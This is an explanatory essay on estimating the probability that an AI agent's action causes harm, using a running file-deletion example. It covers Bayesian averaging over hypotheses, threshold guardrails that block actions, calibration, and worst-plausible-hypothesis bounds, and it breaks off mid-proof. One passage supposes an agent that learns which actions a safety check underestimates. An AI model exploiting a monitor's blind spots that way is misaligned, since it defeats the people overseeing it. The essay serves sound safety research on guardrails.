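# Estimating the Probability That an AI Agent's Action Causes Harm: Bayesian Posteriors from Finite Data

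## The harm probability and how it is computed

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The harm probability of an action is the probability that taking it in a particular situation breaks a safety rule that people have set for the agent. Nobody can test an agent in every situation it might encounter, so some researchers propose estimating this probability for each action while the agent runs, and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. This is difficult because the estimate must be based on a finite record of past observations, and several incompatible accounts of the world usually fit such a record about equally well. Bayesian statistics handles this by giving each account a weight and using the data to update the weights.

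Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, set out the calculation for AI agents in a general form. The quantity they want is

$$P(H=1 \mid a, x, D),$$

the probability of harm given an action $a$, a context $x$ and data $D$, averaged over the competing accounts of the world.

### What the symbols stand for

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's file storage proposes to delete some old files. The action $a$ is the deletion. The context $x$ is the information available to the safety check, which here is only whether the folder is private to one user or shared by a team. Harm $H$ is 1 if the deletion violates the safety specification (for example, somebody loses a file they needed) and 0 otherwise. The data $D$ are the records of ten earlier deletions, all in private folders and all harmless.

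A hypothesis, written $\tau$, is a complete probabilistic account of how the data and the harm arise. It must assign a probability to every possible record, and a harm probability to every action in every context, including contexts that nobody has yet observed.

Bengio and colleagues, who call a hypothesis a "theory", work this out for an agent that can see the full state of its environment, a set-up known as a Markov decision process. The environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. One observation is the quadruple $(s, a, s', r)$, the data are a sequence of these, and the context is the current state. A hypothesis fixes how probable each next state is after each action. It also covers how the agent behind the record tended to behave and which states it tended to visit. Add a rule $P_{\text{harm}}(H=1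 \mid s')$ for how likely a given state is to count as harmful, and the harm probability under one hypothesis is a sum over everything that could happen next:

$$P(H=1 \mid a, s, \tau) = \sum_{s'} P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s') \times P_\tau(s' \mid s, a).$$

Suppose that under some hypothesis a deletion goes unnoticed with probability 0.75, forces someone to restore a backup with probability 0.10, and destroys the only copy of a needed file with probability 0.15. Suppose also that the specification is vague about backups, so a restore has a 0.5 probability of counting as harm. The harm probability is then 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.20. The rule $P_{\text{harm}}$ takes only the values 0 and 1 when the state shows plainly whether harm occurred. It can take values in between when, for instance, a language model judges a state against a specification written in ordinary prose.

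### Weighing the hypotheses

Each hypothesis starts with a prior, $P(\tau)$, its probability before anyone looks at the data. Its likelihood, $P(D \mid \tau)$, is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}.$$

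The result is the posterior. When the observations are i.i.d. (independent draws from one unchanging distribution), the likelihood is the product of their individual probabilities. Otherwise, each factor must be the probability of an observation given all the earlier ones.

The average harm probability, which statisticians call the posterior predictive, weights each hypothesis's own harm probability by its posterior:

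$$P(H=1 \mid a, x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\; P(H=1 \mid a, x, \tau, D).$$

The data appear a second time on the right because past events can affect the current situation. For example, earlier deletions may already have emptied the folder. The formula also uses the weights $P(\tau \mid D)$ unchanged, which assumes that the agent's choice to propose this action in this context is not evidence about which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues state this independence assumption explicitly. It would fail if the agent had information about the folder that the check lacked, because the proposal would then be evidence about which hypothesis is true.

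### The file-deletion example in full

Three hypotheses are enough to illustrate the calculation. Under hypothesis A, a deletion causes harm with probability 0.01 in any folder. Under B, the probability is 0.20 in any folder. Under C, it is 0.01 in a private folder and 0.90 in a shared one, perhaps because teams keep their only copies in shared folders. The prior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

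Ten harmless runs in private folders have probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 under both A and C, which give the same harm probability for private folders. Under B, the probability is 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.107.

| Hypothesis | Harm, private | Harm, shared | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.8139 | 0.968 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.107 | 0.0086 | 0.010 |
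| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.904 | 0.0181 | 0.022 |

The products sum to about 0.8406, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. (The likelihoods leave out the probability that all ten runs would fall in private folders. If the three hypotheses agree on how the agent picked its folders, that factor is the same for all of them and cancels.)

For a private folder, the average harm probability is 0.968 × 0.01 + 0.010 × 0.20 + 0.022 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012. For a shared folder, it is 0.968 × 0.01 + 0.010 × 0.20 + 0.022 × 0.90 ≈ 0.031. Before any data, these averages were about 0.025 and 0.043, so ten clean runs halved the first and reduced the second by a little over a quarter.

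Most of the remaining shared-folder figure, about 0.019 of the 0.031, comes from C, which has a weight of only about 2%. More harmless private runs would not remove this contribution. Each one multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.80/0.99, so B's weight falls quickly, but it leaves the odds of C against A unchanged. After a million such runs, C would still have one forty-fifth of A's weight, as it did at the start, and the average for a shared folder would settle near 0.029.

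A single run in a shared folder would be far more informative. If it caused no harm, the weight of C would fall from 2.2% to about 0.2%. If it did cause harm, the weight would rise to about 62%, and the average harm probability of the next shared deletion would be about 0.58. But getting that observation requires taking the action whose safety is in question.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a medical example with the same structure. They ask how far an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome, and two causal models produce identical observations under both treatments. The models differ for patients on a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one value.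 The average utilities of the two treatments are then 0.2 and 0.8 in one model but 0.8 and 0.4 in the other, so the better treatment depends on which model is correct. An observer can't determine this from any amount of the original data, because both models fit it equally well.

### The true harm probability and the estimate

The harm probability of a deletion in a shared folder is 0.90 if hypothesis C is right and 0.01 if A is right. None of the three hypotheses gives a probability of 0.031. That number describes the state of someone's evidence, and new evidence can change it without changing the process that determines whether a team loses its files.

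The true harm probability is the probability of harm under the unknown process that generates the data, which Bengio and colleagues write as $\tau^*$. It need not be 0 or 1, since even a perfect account of the world may leave some outcomes to chance. A safety check can only estimate or bound this probability from the data. Such estimates and bounds usually assume realizability, meaning that $\tau^*$ is among the hypotheses and has a prior above zero. In the example, this means that A, B or C is exactly right, which is implausible for a real file system.

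In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the unknown true probabilities, the exact posterior after $n$ observations, and the output of a neural network trained to approximate that posterior. The exact posterior can differ from the true probabilities because there is too little data, the prior is bad, or every hypothesis is wrong, and more computation fixes none of these problems. More computation does help when the network's output differs from the exact posterior because of insufficient training.

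### A single unknown rate

Often the only unknown is one number, the rate $\theta$ at which an action does harm. Every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is then a hypothesis, and the sum over hypotheses becomes an integral. The usual prior for a rate is the Beta distribution, with two positive parameters $u$ and $v$ and a density proportional to $\theta^{u-1}(1-\theta)^{v-1}$. If $k$ of $n$ independent runs did harm, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with parameters $u+k$ and $v+n-k$. The average harm probability of the next run is its mean:

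$$P(H=1 \mid D) = \frac{u+k}{u+v+n}.$$

The parameters therefore act like imaginary earlier runs, $u$ harmful and $v$ harmless. Setting $u=v=1$ makes every harm rate equally probable initially. Ten harmless runs then give a harm probability of 1/12, or about 0.083, and one harmful run after that raises it to 2/13, or about 0.154.

The 0.083 is seven times the private-folder average from the three hypotheses, on the same data. Much of the gap comes from the priors' different starting averages, but some comes from their shapes. A Beta prior with $u=1$ and $v=39$ has the same starting average as the three hypotheses in a private folder, 0.025, but ten harmless runs lower it only to 0.020, while they lower the three-hypothesis average to 0.012.

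A single rate also cannot represent a hypothesis like C. If one $\theta$ covers all folders, ten clean private runs lower the estimated risk for shared folders as much as for private ones. If each type of folder has its own independent rate, the private runs leave the estimate for shared folders at 0.5 under the uniform prior. In the three-hypothesis model, the private runs lower the estimate for shared folders, but by less than for private ones, because the hypotheses specify how the two types of folder are related.

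### What a guardrail does with the number

A guardrail is a check that refuses an action whose estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold. In the version that Bengio and colleagues tested, the guardrail checks the possible actions before each choice, removes those that fail, and lets the agent pick from the rest. If no action passes, the episode ends. With a threshold of 0.02 on the average harm probability, the file agent may delete files in private folders, where that probability is 0.012, but not in shared ones, where it is 0.031. With a threshold of 0.05, it may do both.

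The threshold applies to each action separately, so a limit that looks strict for a single deletion can be lax for an agent that takes many actions in a day. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions in a row, each with a harm probability of 0.1, lead to harm about 93% of the time.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) build a larger proposal around this kind of check in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain observations, with no goals of its own. It would run alongside an agent, compute the probabilities of various harms from each action the agent proposes, and allow or block the action depending on how much risk people are willing to accept.

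An absolute threshold doesn't account for the harm that doing nothing can cause. The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore compares releasing a prediction with withholding it, and withholds it when release would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set amount. For the file agent, the comparison would be between deleting the files and leaving them alone. If leaving them carried a harm probability of 0.005 (a full disk might stop a backup), the log-odds would be −5.29 for leaving and −3.44 for deleting, an increase of 1.85, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 6.4. The comparison makes sense only if the alternative is reasonably safe, and the paper notes that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default action.

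### What counts as harm

Everything above assumes a settled definition of $H$, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what harm is. On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula that compares the actual outcome with the outcome under a default action. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. By their measure, the second treatment harms the 10% of patients who die from it but would have lived untreated, while the first has no such patients and harms nobody.

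*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead defines an action as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than both a default level of well-being and the outcome some alternative would have brought. Its notion of cause is also more permissive than the simple counterfactual test, which asks what would have happened otherwise. If the agent deletes a file that a scheduled clean-up would have wiped an hour later, the deletion does no harm under the counterfactual test, but the agent can still count as having caused the loss under the causal definition. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the same two treatments harm 16% and 20% of patients, partly because the comparison includes both treatments and no treatment at once.

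The Bayesian calculation works with either definition because it needs only an event that either happens or does not. Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of event open, but that choice determines which past runs are recorded as harmful. A yes-or-no event also does not record severity, so a lost draft and a lost payroll database both count as $H=1$ unless the designers define separate events, each with its own threshold.

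### Which number to act on

In the shared-folder example, the guardrail's decision can depend on which harm probability it uses. The average is 0.031, so a check with a threshold of 0.05 allows the deletion. A more cautious check uses the highest harm probability under any hypothesis that is still plausible. If a weight of 2% is enough for hypothesis C to count as plausible, that probability is 0.90, and the same threshold blocks the deletion. Other methods use counts of observed failures to put an upper bound on the failure rate, but ten runs in private folders provide no such counts for shared ones. Nobody can list every hypothesis about a real company's files, so another proposal is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior probability directly. These approaches differ in how much they rely on the prior, how much they rely on the likelihood model to link the record to harm correctly,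 and how much computation they allow before the agent acts.

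## Averaging over all hypotheses

The simplest argument for acting on the average harm probability comes from costs and benefits. Suppose that deleting the files in the shared folder frees storage worth $b$ and causes damage $d$ if harm occurs, while refusing brings neither. Under a single hypothesis $\tau$, the expected gain from deleting is $b - d\,P(H=1 \mid a,x,\tau)$. Nobody knows which hypothesis is right, so the gain has to be weighted by the posterior:

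$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\big[\,b - d\,P(H=1 \mid a,x,\tau)\,\big] = b - d\,P(H=1 \mid a,x,D).$$

Because the gain is linear in the harm probability, it depends on the hypotheses only through their average harm probability. The check should refuse the action when this average times the damage $d$ exceeds the benefit $b$, or equivalently when the average is above $b/d$.

In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter gives the general threshold for choosing between two responses. Applied here, it is the loss from a needless refusal divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from wrongly allowing a harm. The loss from a needless refusal is $b$, and wrongly allowing a harm loses $d-b$ more than refusing would, so the threshold is again $b/d$.

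In the shared folder, where the average probability of harm is 0.031, the check should refuse if the damage is more than about 32 times the benefit. The earlier thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05 correspond to damage of 50 and 20 times the benefit. At 50 times, the expected damage is 1.55 times the benefit, so the check refuses. At 20 times, it is 0.62 times the benefit, so the check allows the deletion.

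A check that used only the most likely hypothesis, A, would put the probability of harm at 0.01 and allow the deletion in both cases. Bengio and colleagues make this comparison in arguing for their Scientist AI. Standard training methods let a network assign all its probability to one explanation when several fit the data equally well, and the action may be safe under that explanation. Averaging keeps the others in the calculation. It also helps when a safety rule is ambiguous, because an action that is dangerous under only some plausible readings can still have a high enough average probability of harm for the check to block it.

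### Coherence

Another argument, based on consistency, goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets it out in terms of bets. A person's betting quotient for a claim is the price at which they think it fair to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. If their quotients break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that guarantees them a loss even though they consider each bet fair. If their quotients obey the rules, no such set exists, given suitable restrictions on the bets.

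Suppose the engineers who run the file check accept the posterior weights and each hypothesis's harm probability, but quote 0.90 as the probability of harm in the shared folder. They should then value a bet that pays $1 if A is right and harm occurs at 0.97 cents, and the matching bets for B and C at 0.20 and 1.94 cents. A bookmaker buys all three bets from the engineers for 3.1 cents and sells them a bet that pays $1 if harm occurs for 90 cents. If harm occurs, the engineers collect $1 and pay out $1, because exactly one hypothesis is right. If it doesn't, no bet pays. The engineers lose 86.9 cents either way. Given their other numbers, the only probability of harm they can quote without exposing themselves to a sure loss is 0.031.

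David Lewis devised similar bets against people who plan to update by a rule other than Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, one harmful shared deletion should raise the average from 0.031 to 0.58. If the engineers commit in advance to raising it only to 0.30, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of (0.58 − 0.30) × 0.031, or a little under a cent per dollar.

The engineers face no actual bookmaker and could decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the more defensible reading, that the sure loss reveals inconsistent evaluations. It also concludes that Lewis's bets count only against committing in advance to another updating rule. Gallow goes further in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), arguing that the betting arguments for Bayesian updating are invalid.

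Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows that 0.90 is the wrong probability of harm for people with these beliefs. They could agree that the probability is 0.031 and still refuse the deletion because one plausible hypothesis gives 0.90. The betting argument doesn't rule out this policy for deciding when to act.

### Calibration

The average is also calibrated if true processes occur in the proportions given by the prior. Suppose there are 100,000 companies, with A true at 90,000, B at 8,000 and C at 2,000. Each runs ten private deletions. All ten are harmless at about 81,394 of the A companies, 859 of the B companies and 1,809 of the C companies. If each of these 84,062 companies then deletes files in a shared folder, about 814 + 172 + 1,628 = 2,614 of those deletions do harm, or 3.1%, which matches the average.

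The match is exact in general because, among companies with the same record, the hypotheses occur in the proportions given by the posterior. Statisticians use this fact to test software. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data, and check whether the original parameters look like draws from the computed posterior (*Approximate posterior recalibration*, 2026). The same check also applies to predictions (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025).

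This result describes what a Bayesian should expect more than what will happen, because a real company is not a random draw from anybody's prior. Dawid proved a strong version of it in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He showed that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He considered this an embarrassment for the theory, since no sensible forecaster is that confident. He also showed that the forecasts will in fact be calibrated if the model includes the true process, the prior covers the whole model and enough data would identify the truth.

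Oakes (1985) proved that no prior is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, if harm occurs exactly when its forecast probability is below one half, the frequency of harm is 100% after those low forecasts and zero after the rest. An agent that had learned to find actions whose risk a check underestimates would similarly make harm more frequent after low forecasts.

### A limit on total prediction error

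A classical theorem, due to Ray Solomonoff, drops the assumption that truths come from the prior. It needs only a finite or countable set of hypotheses that includes the true process $\tau^*$ with a prior above zero. Let $z_t$ be the $t$-th observation and $z_{<t}$ everything before it. Then, for a record of any length $n$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\tau^*}(\cdot \mid z_{<t})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid z_{<t})\big)\Big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{P(\tau^*)}.$$

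KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution diverges from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its predicted probability, averaged over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is also over records generated by the true process.

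The proof starts from the averaged probability of a whole record, which is the sum of $P(\tau)P_\tau(\text{record})$ over all hypotheses. One term in that sum is $P(\tau^*)P_{\tau^*}(\text{record})$, so the averaged probability is at least $P(\tau^*)$ times the true one. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the averaged one therefore can't exceed $\ln(1/P(\tau^*))$. That logarithm is the sum of the corresponding logarithms for each successive prediction, so taking expectations gives the theorem.

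If C is true, the limit is ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9 nats. If A is true, it is about 0.1. The limit does not depend on the length of the record, so the errors must eventually fade. Hutter shows that the expected sum of squared differences between true and predicted probabilities stays within the same limit. For a yes-or-no outcome, each squared error counts twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so if C is true, at most 196 predictions are expected to be off by more than 0.1, even in an endless record.

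Hutter also uses this result to bound the extra loss from acting on the average instead of the true process. If each loss is between 0 and 1, and acting on the true process has an expected total loss of $L$, then acting on the average adds at most $K+\sqrt{4LK+K^2}$, where $K$ is the limit in nats. With $K = 3.9$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the extra loss is at most about 129, or 13%, and the percentage shrinks as $L$ grows. This is probably the best theoretical reason to trust the average, because it compares the average with knowing the truth.

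The guarantee holds in expectation, so predictions from an unlucky record can be worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives an example with two hypotheses, a fair coin and a process that always produces ones. If the coin is fair but the record happens to start with a long run of ones, the average shifts towards the wrong hypothesis and its predictions get steadily worse until the first zero rules that hypothesis out.

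A bigger problem for a safety check is that the theorem covers only predictions of what is observed. Suppose C is true and the agent deletes files only in private folders. A and C give identical predictions there, so the only error comes from B, and the total divergence over an endless record is ln(1/0.92), or about 0.08 nats. That is well within the theorem's bound, but the averaged probability of harm for a shared folder stays near 0.029, when the true probability is 0.90.

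The decision result has the same gap, because Hutter assumes that actions do not influence the environment. People can see whether it rained even if they didn't carry an umbrella, but when a check refuses a deletion, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. If C is true and the check allows the first shared deletion, that one prediction accounts for about 2.8 of the 3.9 nats, and the deletion has a 90% chance of causing harm before the average can adjust.

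Bengio and colleagues (2024) also note in a footnote that a hypothesis about the record determines what follows an action only if it gives that action a probability above zero. If every hypothesis gives shared deletions zero probability, the consequences of those deletions have to be specified separately.

### When the correct hypothesis is in the minority

Bengio and colleagues explain the main objection by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. Averaging gives the members equal votes, which works if most of them agree with the correct member about the danger. But if the correct member of a ten-person committee gives a harm probability of 0.90 and the others give 0.01, the average is 0.099. A check with a threshold of 0.10 would then allow an action that will probably do harm. In the file example,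 hypothesis C could be the correct member's theory.

A supporter of averaging can accept all of this. Among the imaginary companies with ten clean private runs, C is true at about one in 46, so refusing shared deletions at every company gives up the benefit at the other 45. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on $b$ and $d$, which the threshold already takes into account. The objection is much stronger if the aim is to guarantee that the true harm probability is below some level, as Bengio and colleagues wanted to do in that paper. The average can't guarantee this, because it can be far below the true probability when the true hypothesis has little weight.

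### A hundred deletions

Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent asks to clear 100 similar shared folders, and the same unknown hypothesis applies to all of them. The expected number of harmful deletions is 3.1, the same as if each deletion had an independent 0.031 chance of harm, but the distribution around that average is very different.

| Outcome of 100 shared deletions | Independent, 0.031 each | One unknown hypothesis for all |
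|---|---|---|
| Expected number harmful | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Chance that none do harm | 4% | 35% |
| Chance that 10 or more do harm | about 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Chance that 80 or more do harm | practically 0 | 2.2% |

Of the hundred deletions, about one does harm if A is right, about 20 if B is right, and about 90 if C is right. None of the hypotheses makes a total near three as typical as independent risks of 0.031 would. The 0.031 comes largely from a 2.2% chance that nearly every deletion does harm, so the errors do not average out over the hundred.

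The dependence has a simple form. For two deletions $i$ and $j$ in different shared folders,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H_i, H_j) = \mathrm{Var}_{\tau}\big[P(H=1 \mid a,x,\tau)\big],$$

where the variance is taken over the posterior. The more the hypotheses disagree about an action, the more its repetitions succeed or fail together. In the example, the correlation between any two deletions is about 0.56, and the standard deviation of the total is about 13, compared with 1.7 for independent risks.

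This also limits the calibration argument. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes along the way, and who treats the events as interchangeable, expects to be calibrated only if the events are also independent. A hundred deletions approved in one batch are not independent.

Feedback helps a great deal. If somebody reports each harm before the next deletion, a harmful first deletion raises the average to 0.58, and a check with a threshold of 0.05 stops the agent. Under C, the company would most likely lose files from one folder instead of 90. But this requires people to notice the harm quickly. A team may not notice a file is gone until the end of the financial year, and many copies of the agent may be deleting files at once.

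### Putting the caution in the loss function

The averager replies that the check should treat the hundred deletions as one decision and weight the worst outcomes heavily. The posterior already includes the 2.2% chance of a disaster. Suppose each deletion brings a benefit of 1 and has a 0.031 probability of causing harm, and each harm does 20 in damage. The batch then has a benefit of 100 and an expected damage of 62, so the check allows it. Now suppose losing the files in 80 or more folders would do another 5,000 in damage, because the company could no longer operate. This adds about 108 to the expected damage, bringing it to 170, so the check blocks the batch even though each deletion's harm probability is unchanged.

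Raising the probability to 0.90 would also block the batch, but it would block a single deletion of worthless drafts too. Keeping probability and loss separate lets the check treat these cases differently, and lets people argue about how bad an outcome is without changing their estimate of how likely it is.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 partly follows this approach. It acts on the averaged posterior and relies on the threshold for caution. Its safety result likewise holds relative to the posterior, not the true process, and does not cover harms from honest mistakes caused by too little data, such as a disaster under C.

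The reply seems right to me about what an ideal decision-maker should do, but it is hard for the people who build the check to follow. They have to anticipate the disaster well enough to put a number on how bad it would be, and trust the small weight that multiplies that number. In the batch decision, the extra 108 is 5,000 times C's posterior weight. If the prior for C had been 0.002 instead of 0.02, the extra would have been about 11 and the check would have allowed the batch. The ten private runs could not have shown which prior was better, since A and C predicted them equally well.

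## Bounding the risk by the worst plausible hypothesis

In a paper posted in August 2024 and published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Bengio and colleagues bound the true harm probability by the highest estimate from any member of their imaginary committee. Since one member is right, the highest estimate can't be below the correct one. In the ten-person committee the highest is 0.90, so the check blocks the action.

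Taking the maximum over all hypotheses would stop an agent from doing anything, because a large enough set always includes one that gives harm a high probability. The maximum should therefore cover only hypotheses that are still credible, as measured by the posterior. The difficulty is deciding how low a hypothesis's posterior probability must be before it can be left out. Bengio and colleagues give one answer for i.i.d. data and another for data of any kind.

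### I.i.d. data

Write $D_t$ for the first $t$ observations and $h(\tau)$ for the harm probability that hypothesis $\tau$ gives to the proposed action. The rule for i.i.d. data finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability,

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D_t)\,h(\tau),$$

and uses $h(\tilde\tau)$ as the estimate. In the shared folder the products are 0.0097 for A, 0.0020 for B and 0.0194 for C. The rule picks C and gives 0.90. In a private folder it picks A and gives 0.01.

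The proof that this number eventually bounds the true harm probability has two steps. The first is a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and that the data are then drawn i.i.d. from that hypothesis. The posterior probability of any group of hypotheses is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit. The frequencies of observations in an infinite data set identify the true hypothesis if no two hypotheses give the same distribution. So the limit is 1 for groups that contain the true hypothesis and 0 for the others.

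Doob's theorem holds with probability 1 over draws from the prior, so it can fail only for hypotheses whose total prior is zero. The true hypothesis $\tau^*$ is not among them when the set of hypotheses is finite or countable and $\tau^*$ has a positive prior. Its posterior therefore approaches 1 and eventually stays above that of every other hypothesis.

The second step takes one line. Once $\tau^*$ has the largest posterior,

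$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D_t)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\tau^*$ maximises the posterior, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ maximises the product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D_t)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$.

The weakness is that the theorem guarantees the bound only "from some point on", after some number of observations $N$. It doesn't specify $N$, and nothing in the record shows that $N$ has been passed. If B is right, ten private deletions still have an 11% chance of all being harmless. In that case, the rule picks A and gives 0.01 for the next private deletion, when the true probability is 0.20. The rule's estimate is even lower than the average harm probability of 0.012, so the rule is not always more cautious than averaging.

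The wait is shorter when the hypotheses' predictions differ more. On average, each observation raises the log of the ratio between the true hypothesis's posterior and a rival's by the relative entropy between their predictions. If A is true, each private run adds about 0.18 nats against B but nothing against C. With only private runs, A and C therefore violate the assumption that all hypotheses are distinct. The rule picks C in the shared folder only because C's harm probability is 90 times A's, which more than offsets its weight being one forty-fifth of A's. If C's prior were 0.005, the rule would pick A and give 0.01, however many private runs were observed.

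A few shared deletions in the record would fix this. If they made up 1% of the deletions and C were right, C would gain about 0.038 nats on A per deletion and would typically overtake it after about 100 deletions. But a safety check would require knowing how often such informative cases occur, and Bengio and colleagues get a rate of convergence only by adding assumptions, such as a common limit on how much these gains vary.

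### Data that are not i.i.d.

An agent's record is rarely i.i.d. The agent learns from earlier deletions, moves to other folders, and changes the file system. In this setting, the true hypothesis may never become the most probable, even with unlimited data.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation, which is a 0 or a 1. The true hypothesis assigns probability $\delta$ to a 1, and its rival assigns it probability 1. Both treat every later observation as a fair coin toss. If the first observation is a 1, the posterior shifts towards the wrong hypothesis, and no later data can shift it back. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of 0.02 for the true hypothesis, its posterior drops to about 0.00102 and stays there.

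The truth lost a factor of about 20 in this example, and the chance of that was one in 20. It turns out that a loss of this size can never be much more likely. The proof follows the inverse posterior of the truth, $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid D_t)$, which is large when the truth looks implausible. If $z$ is the next observation and the truth generates it, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = \sum_{z} P_{\tau^*}(z \mid D_t)\; \frac{\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D_t)\,P_\tau(z \mid D_t)}{P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\,P_{\tau^*}(z \mid D_t)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(\tau^* \mid D_t)} = W_t,$$

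where the sum covers the observations that are possible under the truth. The factor $P_{\tau^*}(z \mid D_t)$ cancels. What remains on top is the averaged probability of $z$, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. (They add up to less than 1 when some other hypothesis expects observations that the truth rules out.) So the inverse posterior never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

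In the file example, suppose C is right and the agent has completed ten clean private runs. C's posterior is then 0.0215, and its inverse is 46.5. The agent next deletes files in a shared folder. If the deletion does harm, which has probability 0.90, C's posterior rises to 0.62 and the inverse falls to 1.61. If it does no harm, which has probability 0.10, the posterior falls to 0.0022 and the inverse rises to 450.3. The expected inverse after the deletion is 0.90 × 1.61 + 0.10 × 450.3 ≈ 46.5, the same as before.

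The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. For any non-negative supermartingale and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$P\Big(\sup_t W_t \ge \lambda\Big) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock whose price is $W_t$. Since the price never rises in expectation, nobody can expect to profit from holding the stock. Suppose an investor buys at $W_0$ and plans to sell when the price first reaches $\lambda$. If the price had more than a $W_0/\lambda$ chance of reaching $\lambda$, the plan would bring in more than $W_0$ on average, which is impossible.

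The starting price is $W_0 = 1/P(\tau^*)$. Setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ makes the right-hand side $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The posterior of the true hypothesis may drop below its prior, even permanently, but it is unlikely ever to fall below $\delta$ times its prior. This bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the engineers can check the posterior after every deletion without weakening the guarantee. The two-hypothesis example shows that the bound can't be much higher in general. Ville's inequality is also "quite tight" in practice, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

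### The plausible set and the cautious bound

The check uses the floor to decide which hypotheses it may drop. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, from largest to smallest, and includes a hypothesis in the plausible set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in this set assigns to the action.

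The definition comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which uses it to build a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator gives each possible action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. The remaining probability, which is large when the models disagree, is the chance that the imitator asks the human to choose. The paper adapts this method from a "pessimistic" agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). A guardrail can use the same set of plausible models, but it needs the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of an action.

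The truth stays in this set if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. The total weight of the truth and all likelier hypotheses is at most 1, so $\alpha$ times that total is at most $\alpha$. The truth therefore always qualifies, and the maximum over the set can't be below its harm probability. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every time, action and context,

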